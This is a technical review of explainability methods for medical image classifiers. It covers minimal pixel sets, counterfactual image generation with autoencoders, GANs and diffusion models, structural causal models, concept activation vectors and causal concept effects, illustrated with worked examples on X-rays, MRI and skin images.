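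One easy check is to run the classifier on a fully masked image. If the blank image gets the diagnosis being explained, no pixels are needed, so the explanation is by definition the empty set. A classifier with only two possible outputs must give one of them to the blank image, and if that output is "no tumour", ReX can explain positive results but returns an empty explanation for negative ones. Blake and colleagues left out the healthy slices because they lacked a clear definition of what would explain them. Chockler and Halpern argue that the underlying theory can handle "no tumour" without modification, because it lets the user choose which alternatives to consider.

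The obvious improvement is a better background. CLEAR Image, which also explains predictions using pixels, generates a healthy-looking version of the same X-ray and divides the image into segments. It swaps segments between the two versions, records the classifier's scores, and fits a regression equation that treats the segments as causes of the score. Its developers designed it with redundant patches in mind. The score for the two redundant patches is a + b − ab, so an equation with a separate term for each patch but no product term will give the wrong score.

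CLEAR Image is less simple than ReX but addresses a more realistic question. It gives a number for each segment where ReX gives a yes or no, and its altered images look like X-rays. But its answer depends on how well the equation fits, where the segment boundaries fall and how the image generator depicts a healthy version of the same chest. Blake and colleagues mention using generated healthy tissue in ReX as a future direction.

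### What the pixels show

Even with a perfect background, the doctor would get an outline of a region but no description of what the classifier responded to in it. Suppose ReX marks the lower left lung on a chest X-ray. The outline would be the same whether the classifier responded to a consolidation, fluid around the lung, a tube crossing the area or the texture that one manufacturer's scanner leaves on every image. Kelly and Chockler acknowledge this and say they do not intend to present causal explanations as easier to interpret than other kinds.

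Masking can remove a region but cannot change one property of it while keeping the others. Blake and colleagues suspect that eyeballs look like tumours to the classifier because both have sharp edges. This is a good hypothesis, but masking cannot test it, because covering the eye also removes its brightness, shape and position. Testing it requires a scan in which the eye is still present but has softer edges. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues have begun to use ReX's output as a starting point for edited images.

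## Edited scans that change the diagnosis

No archive holds the same brain scan with a softer-edged eyeball, so a researcher who wants one has to make it. An edited copy of a scan that gets a different diagnosis from the same classifier is called a counterfactual image. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, describe the task as finding the smallest change that would lead the classifier to another decision. Let x be the original scan, x′ the edited one, f the classifier's score and t its threshold. For a scan with a positive result, the task is to

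minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < t and x′ looking like a real scan

where d measures how different two images are.

If the edited scan didn't have to look real, software could change every pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers the score, and thousands of changes too small to see would together flip the diagnosis. Security researchers call this an adversarial attack. It shows that the classifier's output would have been different, but a doctor would see two scans that look identical.

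### Latent shift

One way to keep the edits realistic is to edit a compressed version of the scan. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, do this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. The encoder E turns an X-ray into a list of numbers z, called its latent code, and the decoder D turns the list back into an X-ray. The decoder has only ever learned to draw chests, so a small change to the code usually produces a slightly different chest and not noise. The method has five steps:

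1. Encode the X-ray: z = E(x).
2. Decode it, run the classifier on the result, and compute the slope of the score for each number in the code: g = ∂f(D(z))/∂z.
3. Move the code along those slopes: z<sub>λ</sub> = z + λg. A negative λ lowers the score and a positive one raises it.
4. Decode the new code, x′<sub>λ</sub> = D(z<sub>λ</sub>), and run the classifier again.
5. Repeat with other values of λ and join the images into a short video, in which the disease fades or grows.

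Suppose the code had only two numbers, 2.0 for the width of the heart and 0.5 for the brightness of the image, and the slopes for "enlarged heart" were 0.3 and 0.1. With λ = −2 the code becomes 1.4 and 0.3, so the new X-ray has a narrower heart and is also a little darker. A viewer will probably notice only the heart. (In a real code, single numbers seldom have such tidy meanings.)

Cohen and colleagues trained the autoencoder separately from the classifiers, so the method works with any classifier whose slopes software can compute. When the autoencoder's code was long, the edits were spotty and did not clearly change the disease. With shorter codes the heart grew and shrank smoothly, but if the code was too short the ribs disappeared. The researchers settled on a code of 4,608 numbers.

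One pneumothorax classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, but the areas that changed in its edited X-rays barely overlapped with the experts' outlines (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1). A radiologist who reviewed the explanations was sure that the classifier sometimes reported a pneumothorax just because the X-ray showed a chest tube.

In *Development of a deep learning method to identify acute ischaemic stroke lesions*, Fontanella, Li and colleagues (2024) used latent shift to edit brain CT scans, lowering the predicted probability of a stroke lesion to less than 0.01. They then coloured the places where the scan had changed most. The resulting heat map is quick to read, but it doesn't show what changed in those places.

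*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (Maksudov, Curran and Mileo, 2025) replaced the classifier's slopes with a direction for a named finding, found by separating the codes of X-rays with and without it. For an enlarged heart, the best version overlapped with the experts' boxes more than latent shift did (0.36 against 0.29). For small nodules, both methods essentially failed. The direction is the same for every classifier, so the edit shows only how the autoencoder draws the finding. To learn anything about a particular classifier, one has to run it on the edited X-ray.

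### GANs, diffusion models and transplants

Autoencoders tend to produce blurry images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes sharper ones by training a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Mertes and colleagues start from the CycleGAN, which has two generators. G turns healthy X-rays into ones with pneumonia, and F does the reverse. The training penalises the difference between a healthy X-ray x and F(G(x)), so that applying G and then F returns roughly the original image.

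A plain CycleGAN explains nothing about the classifier, because the classifier plays no part in its training. It learns how healthy and diseased X-rays differ in the data. In the invented X-ray with the portable scanner's label, it might erase the consolidation and leave the label, even though the classifier's score depended mostly on the label. Mertes and colleagues therefore add the classifier's decision to the generators' training objective.

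Diffusion models start from noise and remove it step by step, and a classifier's gradients can steer each step toward a chosen diagnosis. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* describes such a system for photographs and scans of the retina. It makes an image of a healthy retina look diseased by adding lesions while keeping the patient's blood vessels and optic disc. Robust classifiers, which are trained to resist adversarial noise, steer the process. Anyone using this method to explain an ordinary classifier should check that the edited image changes that classifier's prediction too.

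Edited scans can also be made without a generator, by copying parts of one real patient's scan into another's. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *MiMICRI*, using heart MRI and a classifier for hypertension. They used software to outline the cavity of the left ventricle, the muscle around it and the cavity of the right ventricle in 100 patients, 21 with a positive prediction and 79 with a negative one. They then swapped every combination of these parts between patients with opposite predictions, which gave 23,226 images.

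Swapping more parts flipped more predictions. Swapping only the muscle of the left ventricle never flipped a prediction, although a thickened muscle is one of the first things doctors look for in severe hypertension. A cardiologist who reviewed the images blamed the method. He said the transplants were "not what a real person looks like", because the muscle encloses the cavity and one cannot change without the other.

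He may be right, but the classifier's AUROC was only 0.65, so it could have been ignoring the muscle. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Swaps between patients with the same prediction would have been a useful control, showing how often a visible seam alone changes the result.

### The same patient without the disease

Latent shift and similar methods start from an outcome and look for a change that produces it, so they do not compute counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, which start from the change. Computing one of Pearl's counterfactuals requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes and on noise.

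Take the ventricles of the brain, cavities full of fluid that tend to grow with age. Suppose their volume in millilitres follows the invented equation

V = 20 + 0.4(age − 60) + 8D + u

where D is 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 otherwise, and u, the noise term, stands for everything else that makes this patient's ventricles larger or smaller. A patient aged 70 has the disease and a volume of 35. What would the volume have been without the disease?

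1. Abduction: infer the patient's noise term. Age and disease account for 20 + 4 + 8 = 32, so u = 3.
2. Action: set D to 0 and leave age and u alone.
3. Prediction: recompute. V = 20 + 4 + 0 + 3 = 27.

If u averages zero, the average healthy 70-year-old has a ventricular volume of 24 ml. The answer for this patient is 27 ml because their ventricles were 3 ml larger than usual for reasons unrelated to the disease. Without the first step, the model could describe only a typical healthy person.

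Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, extended this to whole images by using neural networks as the equations. For quantities such as volume they chose networks that can run backward, which makes the first step exact. Nobody can invert an image network so easily, so an encoder estimates a code z for the general appearance of the scan, and whatever the decoder fails to reproduce counts as pixel-level noise. In the version they tested, the edited scan is

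x̃ = x + [μ(z; new causes) − μ(z; old causes)]

where μ is the decoder's image. The formula adds only the *difference* between two decoded images to the original scan, so fine detail survives. Latent shift returns the decoder's image itself, blur included.

Researchers trained a model on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with age, sex, brain volume and ventricle volume as the causes. Raising a person's age in the model shrank the brain and slightly enlarged the ventricles. Changing the ventricle volume directly had a much more local effect. In both cases the person's pattern of cortical folds stayed the same.

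These edits look convincing, but nobody can check them against the scan the person would have had. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore also ran a test with known answers, using handwritten digits they had altered so that thicker strokes were brighter. When asked to thicken a digit, the full causal model was off by an average of 17.6 brightness levels per pixel. A model whose causal diagram lacked the link from thickness to brightness was off by 31.8, because it drew thick strokes at the old brightness, an error that better networks would not fix.

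A simulated scan of this kind describes only the patient. To learn about a classifier, a researcher can run it on the real and simulated scans and compare the scores. If the simulation is correct, the difference between the scores is the disease's effect on the classifier's output through all the changes it causes in the image.

### Three tests

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes three tests that do not require the true counterfactual. The ventricle equation passes all of them:

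- Composition: setting a cause to the value it already has should change nothing. Setting D to 1 for this patient leaves V at 35.
- Reversibility: changing a cause and changing it back should restore the original. V goes from 35 to 27 and back to 35.
- Effectiveness: after an intervention, the variable should have the value that someone gave it. If an edit sets the ventricle volume to 27, measuring the ventricles in the edited scan should give 27.

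For images, let F(x, c, c′) be the edited version of scan x when its causes change from c to c′. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), which builds causal models from diffusion networks, computes the three errors as follows, with zero as the ideal:

Composition = L<sub>1</sub>(x, F(x, c, c))

Reversibility = L<sub>1</sub>(x, F(F(x, c, c′), c′, c))

Effectiveness = L(c′, Ĉ(F(x, c, c′)))

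L<sub>1</sub> is the absolute difference between two images, L is an error measure suited to the cause, and Ĉ is a tool that estimates the cause from the image. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) also suggests comparing the result of making several edits one at a time with the result of making them all at once. In the ventricle example, moving the patient to age 80 and removing the disease gives 31 in either order.

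A bad model can easily pass any one of these tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless model that always returns the original scan gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. It fails only the effectiveness test, which usually relies on another neural network to read the cause from the image. If that network recognises a disease by a shortcut, an edit that changes only the shortcut will pass.

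The tests also don't suit every method. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) uses a diffusion method that amplifies the requested change, and it omits the composition test as ill-defined for that approach.

According to the theorems cited in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), the tested properties hold in every causal model and together are enough to characterise counterfactuals. If a model passed every test perfectly, its edits would therefore be the counterfactuals of some causal model, but that causal model could still be wrong.

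### What the data cannot settle

More data would not necessarily help, because three models can fit the same records of age, disease and ventricle volume equally well and still give different answers about the patient.

Model A is the equation above. Model B reverses the noise in people with the disease:

V = 20 + 0.4(age − 60) + 8D + (1 − 2D)u

If positive and negative values of u are equally common, this reversal does not change the spread of volumes in either group. In model C, the disease does not affect the ventricles. A hidden condition adds the 8 ml and also causes the disease, so the extra volume and the disease always occur together in the records.

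| | Fit to the records | Average effect if researchers could assign the disease at random | This patient's volume without the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Same | 8 | 27 |
| Model B | Same | 8 | 21 |
| Model C | Same | 0 | 35 |

Under model B, the patient's volume of 35 implies u = −3, because the disease turned the −3 into +3. Without the disease, the volume would be 24 − 3 = 21.

A randomised experiment, if anyone could ethically run one, would distinguish model C from the other two. It would not distinguish A from B, which predict the same results for every group of people and differ only about individuals. Under A, a sick person whose ventricles are large compared with those of other sick people would also have had large ventricles if healthy. Under B, the same person would have had small ones. Most people would reject B as medically odd, but they would be relying on an assumption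 about biology rather than on the records.

Pawlowski and colleagues exclude models like C by assuming that there are no hidden common causes. They acknowledge that the counterfactuals may still not be unique, and that in general nobody can observe the true ones. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews the guarantees available for deep structural causal models, and also takes the causal structure as known.

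Repeat scans could partly solve this problem. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second MRI, taken a few years later, as an approximate counterfactual for age. An earlier scan could similarly serve as an approximate counterfactual for disease. Model A predicts that a scan at 65, before the patient became ill, would show a volume of 25, while model B predicts 19. The comparison assumes that u stayed the same for five years, which researchers could study in people who remain healthy.

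The ambiguity also affects explanations of a classifier. Its score for a given simulated scan is a fact about the classifier, but the claim that it would have classified this patient as healthy without the disease depends on which scan correctly shows the patient without the disease. Scans with volumes of 21, 27 and 35 could receive scores on different sides of the threshold.

### What experts saw in the edits

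The most useful results from edited images so far come from audits, in which experts look at many edits and name what changed. For an audit, the edits have to change the classifier's output in ways people can describe, but they do not have to show what would really have happened to the patient.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers, including two consumer smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions that look like it. The team included the researchers who had exposed the COVID-19 shortcuts. The audit later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

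The team trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. A generator edited each photograph into two versions, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The team sensibly compared the two edited versions with each other. If the generator smooths the skin in every image it produces, both versions will be smooth, so nobody will mistake the smoothing for something that affected the diagnosis.

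Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these pairs, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences. The most common difference for all five classifiers was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which appeared in most pairs. It nearly always shifted the classifiers' output toward malignant, as it would a dermatologist's judgment. The exception was one classifier on close-up images from a dermatoscope, a type of image it had never trained on.

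The dermatologists also found differences that should matter less, including the texture of the skin around the lesion and the colour balance of the photograph. A camera setting could therefore affect whether an app flags a mole.

The counts do not measure how strongly each feature affects a classifier. The two images in a pair can differ in pigmentation, skin texture and colour at once, and the dermatologists may miss a subtle change that has a large effect. DeGrave and colleagues also removed edits with visible flaws before the review. They note that the counts depend partly on the generators' biases and on how well the dermatologists can see each change.

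Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to separate the features. For each task, their team at Google trained a classifier, then used it to guide the training of StylEx, a GAN that learns to rebuild images without altering the classifier's output. The software changes the many numbers in the GAN's internal image code one at a time, keeps those that shift the classifier's prediction most consistently, and shows how each one alters an image. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then discussed what they saw.

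The study covered eight tasks on photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. Many of the features were familiar, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged left ventricle of the heart. Others were less welcome:

- Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner.
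- The exposure of a chest X-ray affected the predicted chance of an abnormality. The panel suspected portable scanners, whose images vary more in exposure and which hospitals use for sicker patients.
- A thicker pale ring around the cornea, a sign of age, *lowered* the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a diabetic eye screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel guessed that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

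One feature, paler eyelid margins, may be a real discovery. It raised the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar, and the panel suggested a link with disease of the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. The link is still a hypothesis, and Lang and colleagues say further research is needed to find the mechanism.

They also say that their results do not establish causality. That is right for the patients, since the results do not show that eyeliner causes anaemia. But the results do show a causal effect on the classifier, because its prediction changed when the software changed one number in the image's code. The panel's name for that change, "eyeliner", is less certain, because the same number may also have altered the lashes or the shadow under the lid. For some of the features, the experts could not describe the change at all.

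### One black box explaining another

Kelly and colleagues, whose edits use ReX, object that all the generator methods explain one black box with another. When a GAN's edit changes the diagnosis, the edit might reflect what the classifier relies on, what the GAN can easily generate, or a quirk of the search.

Cohen and colleagues measured part of this problem. They passed X-rays through the autoencoder without editing them and ran the classifiers again. For X-rays that showed the disease, the scores fell by 0.12 on average. In the worst case, fluid around the lungs, one classifier's average score fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The autoencoder had evidently removed something the classifier was using, and no later edit could reveal it, because it was missing from every image in the video.

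An edited scan that changes the classifier's diagnosis does so regardless of how the edit was made, but the generator determines which of the many possible changes people see. For example, a generator that cannot draw legible text will never reveal that a classifier depends on a scanner label. A feature's absence from the edits is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. If the feature does appear in the edits, that is good evidence that the classifier uses it, provided someone then tests the feature separately.

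Kelly and colleagues' answer is to remove the generator. They start from a scan that the classifier called negative and build an edit from the minimal pixel sets that ReX finds in positive ones:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier called positive, and look up its pixel set.
2. List the brightness values in that set.
3. Place a small rectangle on the negative scan, centred where the other scan's pixel set was, or wherever a clinician chooses.
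4. Move each pixel in the rectangle a step toward the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the diagnosis has not changed, take larger steps. If the steps run out or the image has changed too much, start again with a larger rectangle.
6. When the diagnosis flips, smooth the edges of the edit.

The procedure needs no training and always gives the same result. The team tested it on 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had called negative, correctly or not. The better version used complete pixel sets, which are both sufficient and necessary for the positive result. With a tight limit on how much an image could change, it flipped the diagnosis for 85% of the brain images. It did so for 67% of the skin images, with a somewhat looser limit on one of the two measures of change.

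At those limits, the method beat a GAN and a diffusion model. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the skin images, the GAN, the diffusion model and pasting in the other patient's pixel set each changed the predicted diagnosis in more images than the method did.

This is a reasonable result for a method without a generator, but the comparison favors the method, which searches for small edits, because the score counts only flips made with small edits. The generators also ran with their default settings. The way the GAN succeeded is stronger evidence for the objection. Its edited images resembled one another much more than the originals had, as if it had learned one transformation and applied it to every scan.

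The new method is also biased, because steps 2 and 4 carry over only a list of brightness values, without their arrangement. If the classifier recognised the other patient's tumour by its outline or texture, the edited scan loses that information. Kelly and colleagues say their edits are built from the classifier's own causal evidence, which is true of the brightness values but overstates how much of the evidence is kept. The advantage over a GAN is that anyone can see this bias by reading the six steps.

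### Doing without realism

Kelly and colleagues drop the requirement that an edited scan look real, because they are auditing the classifier. If brightening a small rectangle of healthy brain makes the classifier diagnose a tumour, the hospital should know. A realistic edit might hide this fault by including a whole tumour around the few pixels that changed the diagnosis.

The drawback is that the edits become more like adversarial attacks, which also look for the smallest change that flips the diagnosis. Restricting the edit to one region and a set of borrowed values keeps it visible, but a flip could still mean only that the classifier is fragile. A control would help, as random patch swaps did in the COVID-19 study by DeGrave's team. The researchers could move the same pixels by the same amounts toward values from a *negative* scan. If the diagnosis flipped just as often, the pixel sets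 would have contributed nothing. The published comparison does not include this control.

Unrealistic edits are also hard to describe. The dermatologists could name darker pigmentation and odd skin texture because the edited photographs looked like skin. A doctor who sees a slightly brighter patch in a brain scan learns where a small edit can change the classifier's prediction, but may be unable to name what changed. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find their images useful.

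Realistic and unrealistic edits suit different stages of an investigation. Realistic edits from a generator are good for finding features that may affect the model's prediction, since they can show experts a change that nobody thought to look for. Testing one of those features requires an edit so simple that everyone can see what it does. The exposure of chest X-rays, for example, is easy to test. Lang's team found it with a GAN, but anyone can check it by darkening or lightening the original X-rays by a fixed amount and recording the model's scores.

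## Measuring how much a named finding moves an existing model

Removing a consolidation from an X-ray is harder than darkening the image by a fixed amount, so many researchers instead look for the finding in the classifier's activations, the numbers the network computes between the pixels and the score. A classifier trained only to report pneumonia has no activation labelled "consolidation", so researchers have to work out which pattern of activations corresponds to it.

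### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which learns the pattern from examples:

1. Collect images that show the concept, and a set of random images. Thirty pictures of a concept were sometimes enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
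3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, is the concept activation vector.
4. Take an image with the diagnosis of interest and compute how fast the score rises as the activations move along v. This is the directional derivative, S = ∇h · v, where h is the score as a function of that layer's activations.
5. Repeat step 4 for all images with the diagnosis. The TCAV score is the share of them for which S is positive.

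Suppose the layer has only two activations, v is (0.8, 0.6), and the slopes of the score for one X-ray are 0.3 and −0.1. Then S = 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18, so this X-ray counts as positive.

Any two sets of images will produce some direction, even if the concept images are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

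The medical case was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). For grade 4, the concepts that doctors associate with that grade scored high and an irrelevant concept scored low. For grade 1, aneurysms that normally indicate a higher grade also scored high. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to tell the network to give those aneurysms less weight. The finding was a useful lead, but nobody edited the aneurysms out of the images to see if the grades improved.

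TCAV also did well in a test with a known answer. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions printed on them, some of them wrong, then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who saw saliency maps of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

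### Why the result is a sensitivity

A directional derivative is still a slope, so it can be zero for a finding that matters, as it was for the two redundant patches. The TCAV score also discards the size of the slope. A finding that raises every image's score by 0.001 gets a TCAV score of 1.0, while one that adds 0.5 in 60% of the images and nothing in the rest gets 0.6.

The direction may also capture more than the finding it is named after, because a linear classifier uses whatever separates the example images from the random ones. When Kim and colleagues learned a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs are often pictured in suits. In a hospital, many example images of consolidation will come from portable scanners, so the fitted direction may partly represent the scanner's label.

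### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed measuring an intervention instead. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0) and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

where E is an average over images. In words, add the finding to every image, remove it from every image, and compare the average scores.

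The invented X-ray classifier shows why this differs from comparing the images one already has. Its scores follow the equation

score = 0.2 + 0.1 × consolidation + 0.5 × scanner label

where each variable is 1 if the thing is in the image and 0 if not. An archive holds 100 X-rays. Of the 50 with a consolidation, 40 carry the label, and of the 50 without one, 10 do.

| X-rays | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
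| Consolidation and label | 40 | 0.80 |
| Consolidation only | 10 | 0.30 |
| Label only | 10 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 40 | 0.20 |

The X-rays with a consolidation average (40 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.30) / 50 = 0.70, and those without one average (10 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.20) / 50 = 0.30. The observed difference is 0.40.

If every one of the 100 images is given a consolidation and the labels are left unchanged, half the images still have the label, so the average output is (50 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.55. With the consolidation removed from every image, the average is (50 × 0.70 + 50 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.45. The causal effect of the consolidation is the difference, 0.10. The other 0.30 of the observed difference comes from the label, which raises the output by 0.5 and is 60 percentage points more common among the X-rays with a consolidation (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30).

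A concept direction can reproduce the wrong number exactly. Suppose the network's two activations are the two variables in the equation, and the researcher uses the difference between the groups' average activations as the direction, which is simpler than fitting a linear classifier. The direction is then 1 for consolidation and 0.6 for the label, and one step along it raises the score by 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. A fitted linear classifier could do better here, because the consolidation activation alone separates the groups perfectly. In a real network, where a faint consolidation is harder to detect than printed text, the classifier will probably use the label too.

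Someone who knows about the label can measure the effect of a consolidation correctly without editing any images, by analyzing X-rays with and without the label separately. A consolidation raises the score from 0.70 to 0.80 among those with the label and from 0.20 to 0.30 among those without it, an increase of 0.10 in both groups. But this method requires a record of every property that tends to accompany the finding and also affects the score, and Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list them all for real images.

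Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of a single bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and in the training data 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Switching a bar from red to green did not change the network's prediction, so the causal effect of colour was 0, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. They attribute the high score to the correlation between colour and class. Counting only the signs of the slopes may also have contributed, since even tiny slopes give a score of 1.0 if they are all positive.

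Recolouring a bar is easy, but changing a concept in a real image is harder, so the researchers trained a conditional variational autoencoder, an image generator that takes the concept as an input. They then compared the classifier's scores for pairs of images generated with and without the concept. They warn that the generator can also learn the correlations in its training data, adding cars to a street when asked only for a bicycle. A generator trained on the archive above might likewise draw a scanner label whenever it draws a consolidation, which would move the measured effect back toward 0.40.

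The definition also assumes that each concept can change while the others stay fixed, which makes little sense for findings that rule out or cause one another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* proposes a causal model of concepts for such cases, but demonstrates it on photographs of celebrities' faces, and the fidelity of its explanations has yet to be tested.

### Mediation inside a chest X-ray model

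In *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021) intervened directly on a network's activations. They studied a DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, using MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Software extracted findings from the reports. For each finding, a sparse regression picked out a small set of hidden units whose activations predicted whether the report mentioned it.

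The next step borrows from mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that does not. Here the treatment is an edit by a GAN that flips the classifier's diagnosis, turning an X-ray x into x′. The intermediate variable is the finding's set of units, V. With R for all the other units in the layer, the two effects are

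Indirect effect = E[f(V(x′), R(x)) / f(x) − 1]

Direct effect = E[f(V(x), R(x′)) / f(x) − 1]

For the indirect effect, the finding's units take the values they would have for the edited X-ray, and the rest of the layer keeps its original values. For the direct effect, the finding's units keep their original values, and the rest of the layer takes the values it would have for the edited X-ray.

Suppose an X-ray scores 0.80 for an enlarged heart and its edited version scores 0.20. Transplanting only the units for "cardiac silhouette" brings the score to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.50/0.80 − 1 = −0.375. Transplanting all the other units gives 0.40, a direct effect of −0.50. (The two need not add up to the total of −0.75, because the later layers can combine the units in nonlinear ways.)

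Singla and colleagues ranked the findings for three diagnoses by indirect effect, and the top findings were ones that clinicians associate with each diagnosis. Sets of randomly chosen units had little effect. The indirect effects were largest in the third of the network's four blocks of layers.

The ranking also contained the same ten findings as TCAV's, in a somewhat different order. This agreement may mean that correlations between findings did little harm in this network. But the two methods also share a weakness, because Singla and colleagues chose the units by correlation. If some units respond to the portable scanner's label, they will help to predict reports of consolidation, and the regression may include them in the consolidation set. Changing that set would still be an intervention on the classifier with a real effect on its score, but "consolidation" would be the wrong name for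 what changed. Some units did belong to more than one finding's set.

### Masking named anatomy

A method called MedFocus avoids hidden units by intervening on parts of the image that already have names. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, designed it for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. It works as follows:

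1. Start from a normal reference X-ray on which 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the cardiac silhouette, already have outlines.
2. Carry the outlines over to the patient's X-ray by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move the brightness of one image into the arrangement of the other. The version used here lets the total brightness change, since disease can add or remove white areas. A segmentation network then cleans up the outlines.
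3. Black out a rectangle around one region.
4. Give the model the masked X-ray together with its own original answer, and record how probable each word of that answer is now. Add up the falls in log-probability, ignoring any rises.
5. Repeat for every region and for some combinations, such as both lungs. Report the one with the largest total fall.

Suppose the model's answer is the single word "yes", with a probability of 0.90. Masking the left lung lowers the probability to 0.30, so the log-probability falls by ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.10. Masking the heart lowers the probability to 0.80, a log-probability fall of only 0.12. MedFocus therefore selects the left lung. If no mask lowers the probability below 75% of its original value, MedFocus selects no region and returns the whole image.

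The combinations are a sensible precaution, because pneumonia in both lungs can be redundant in the way the two patches were.

The rule in step 4 works less well for long answers. If masking a region makes each of 100 words 1% less probable, the falls add up to 1.0, nearly as much as the drop from 0.90 to 0.30. Because rises do not count, random fluctuations also add up instead of cancelling. A long answer can therefore pass the 75% test without depending much on any region. It would help to compare the total fall with the fall from masking an irrelevant patch of the same size.

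MedFocus names anatomical regions, so its explanation for the invented X-ray could be "left lung" but never "consolidation". Like a minimal pixel set, it cannot show what in the region affected the prediction. Its advantage over the hidden-unit methods is that it is clear what each name refers to.

### Findings borrowed from an image-text model

Image-text models offer a way to avoid labelling findings by hand, which is expensive. Such a model has one network that turns images into lists of numbers and another that turns sentences into lists of the same length. Training brings each image's list close to the list for its caption. Subtracting the list for "chest X-ray with no finding" from the list for "chest X-ray with pleural effusion" should therefore give a direction for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) without any labelled images.

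To use this direction on an existing classifier, researchers freeze the classifier's weights and train a small translator from its activations to the image-text model's lists of numbers. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler (2024) also train a second translator that turns those lists back into activations. They translate an X-ray's activations, add a weighted mixture of 192 concept directions, translate the result back, and feed it to the classifier's final layer. They adjust the concept weights until the diagnosis flips, while keeping those weights small. The concepts with the largest weights are the explanation.

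For one network, the top five concepts included radiologists' main sign of an enlarged heart 97% of the time and, on average, 46% of the main signs of fluid around the lungs. These figures measure plausibility, and they may overstate how well the method works. The top concepts for an enlarged heart included "increased cardiac diameter", which nearly paraphrases the diagnosis. An image-text model could place the two phrases near each other because reports use them together, regardless of what the classifier relies on.

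Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, used a simpler method that translates in one direction only. They worked mainly with a classifier for ovarian ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic. A linear translator maps from the classifier's frozen image network to BioMedCLIP, an image-text model trained on about 15 million medical image-text pairs. They then added a layer that scores 34 concepts, including ascites (fluid in the abdomen), solid components and papillary projections, and a new final layer that computes the diagnosis from those scores.

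To explain a diagnosis, the software searches for a few concept changes that would flip it:

1. Rank the concepts by how steeply the desired diagnosis's score changes with each.
2. Set the top concept to 0, then to 1, and check the diagnosis each time.
3. If neither flips it, try all four combinations of 0 and 1 for the top two concepts, then all eight for the top three, and so on up to a limit.
4. Stop at the first combination that works.

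Thapa and colleagues describe the result as the minimal set, but the search does not guarantee that. If the third concept would flip the diagnosis alone, the software finds it only in the third round, when it also sets the first two, so the explanation lists three changes when one would have been enough. The new final layer is linear, so its slopes are the same for every patient, and the search always tries the concepts for a given diagnosis in the same order.

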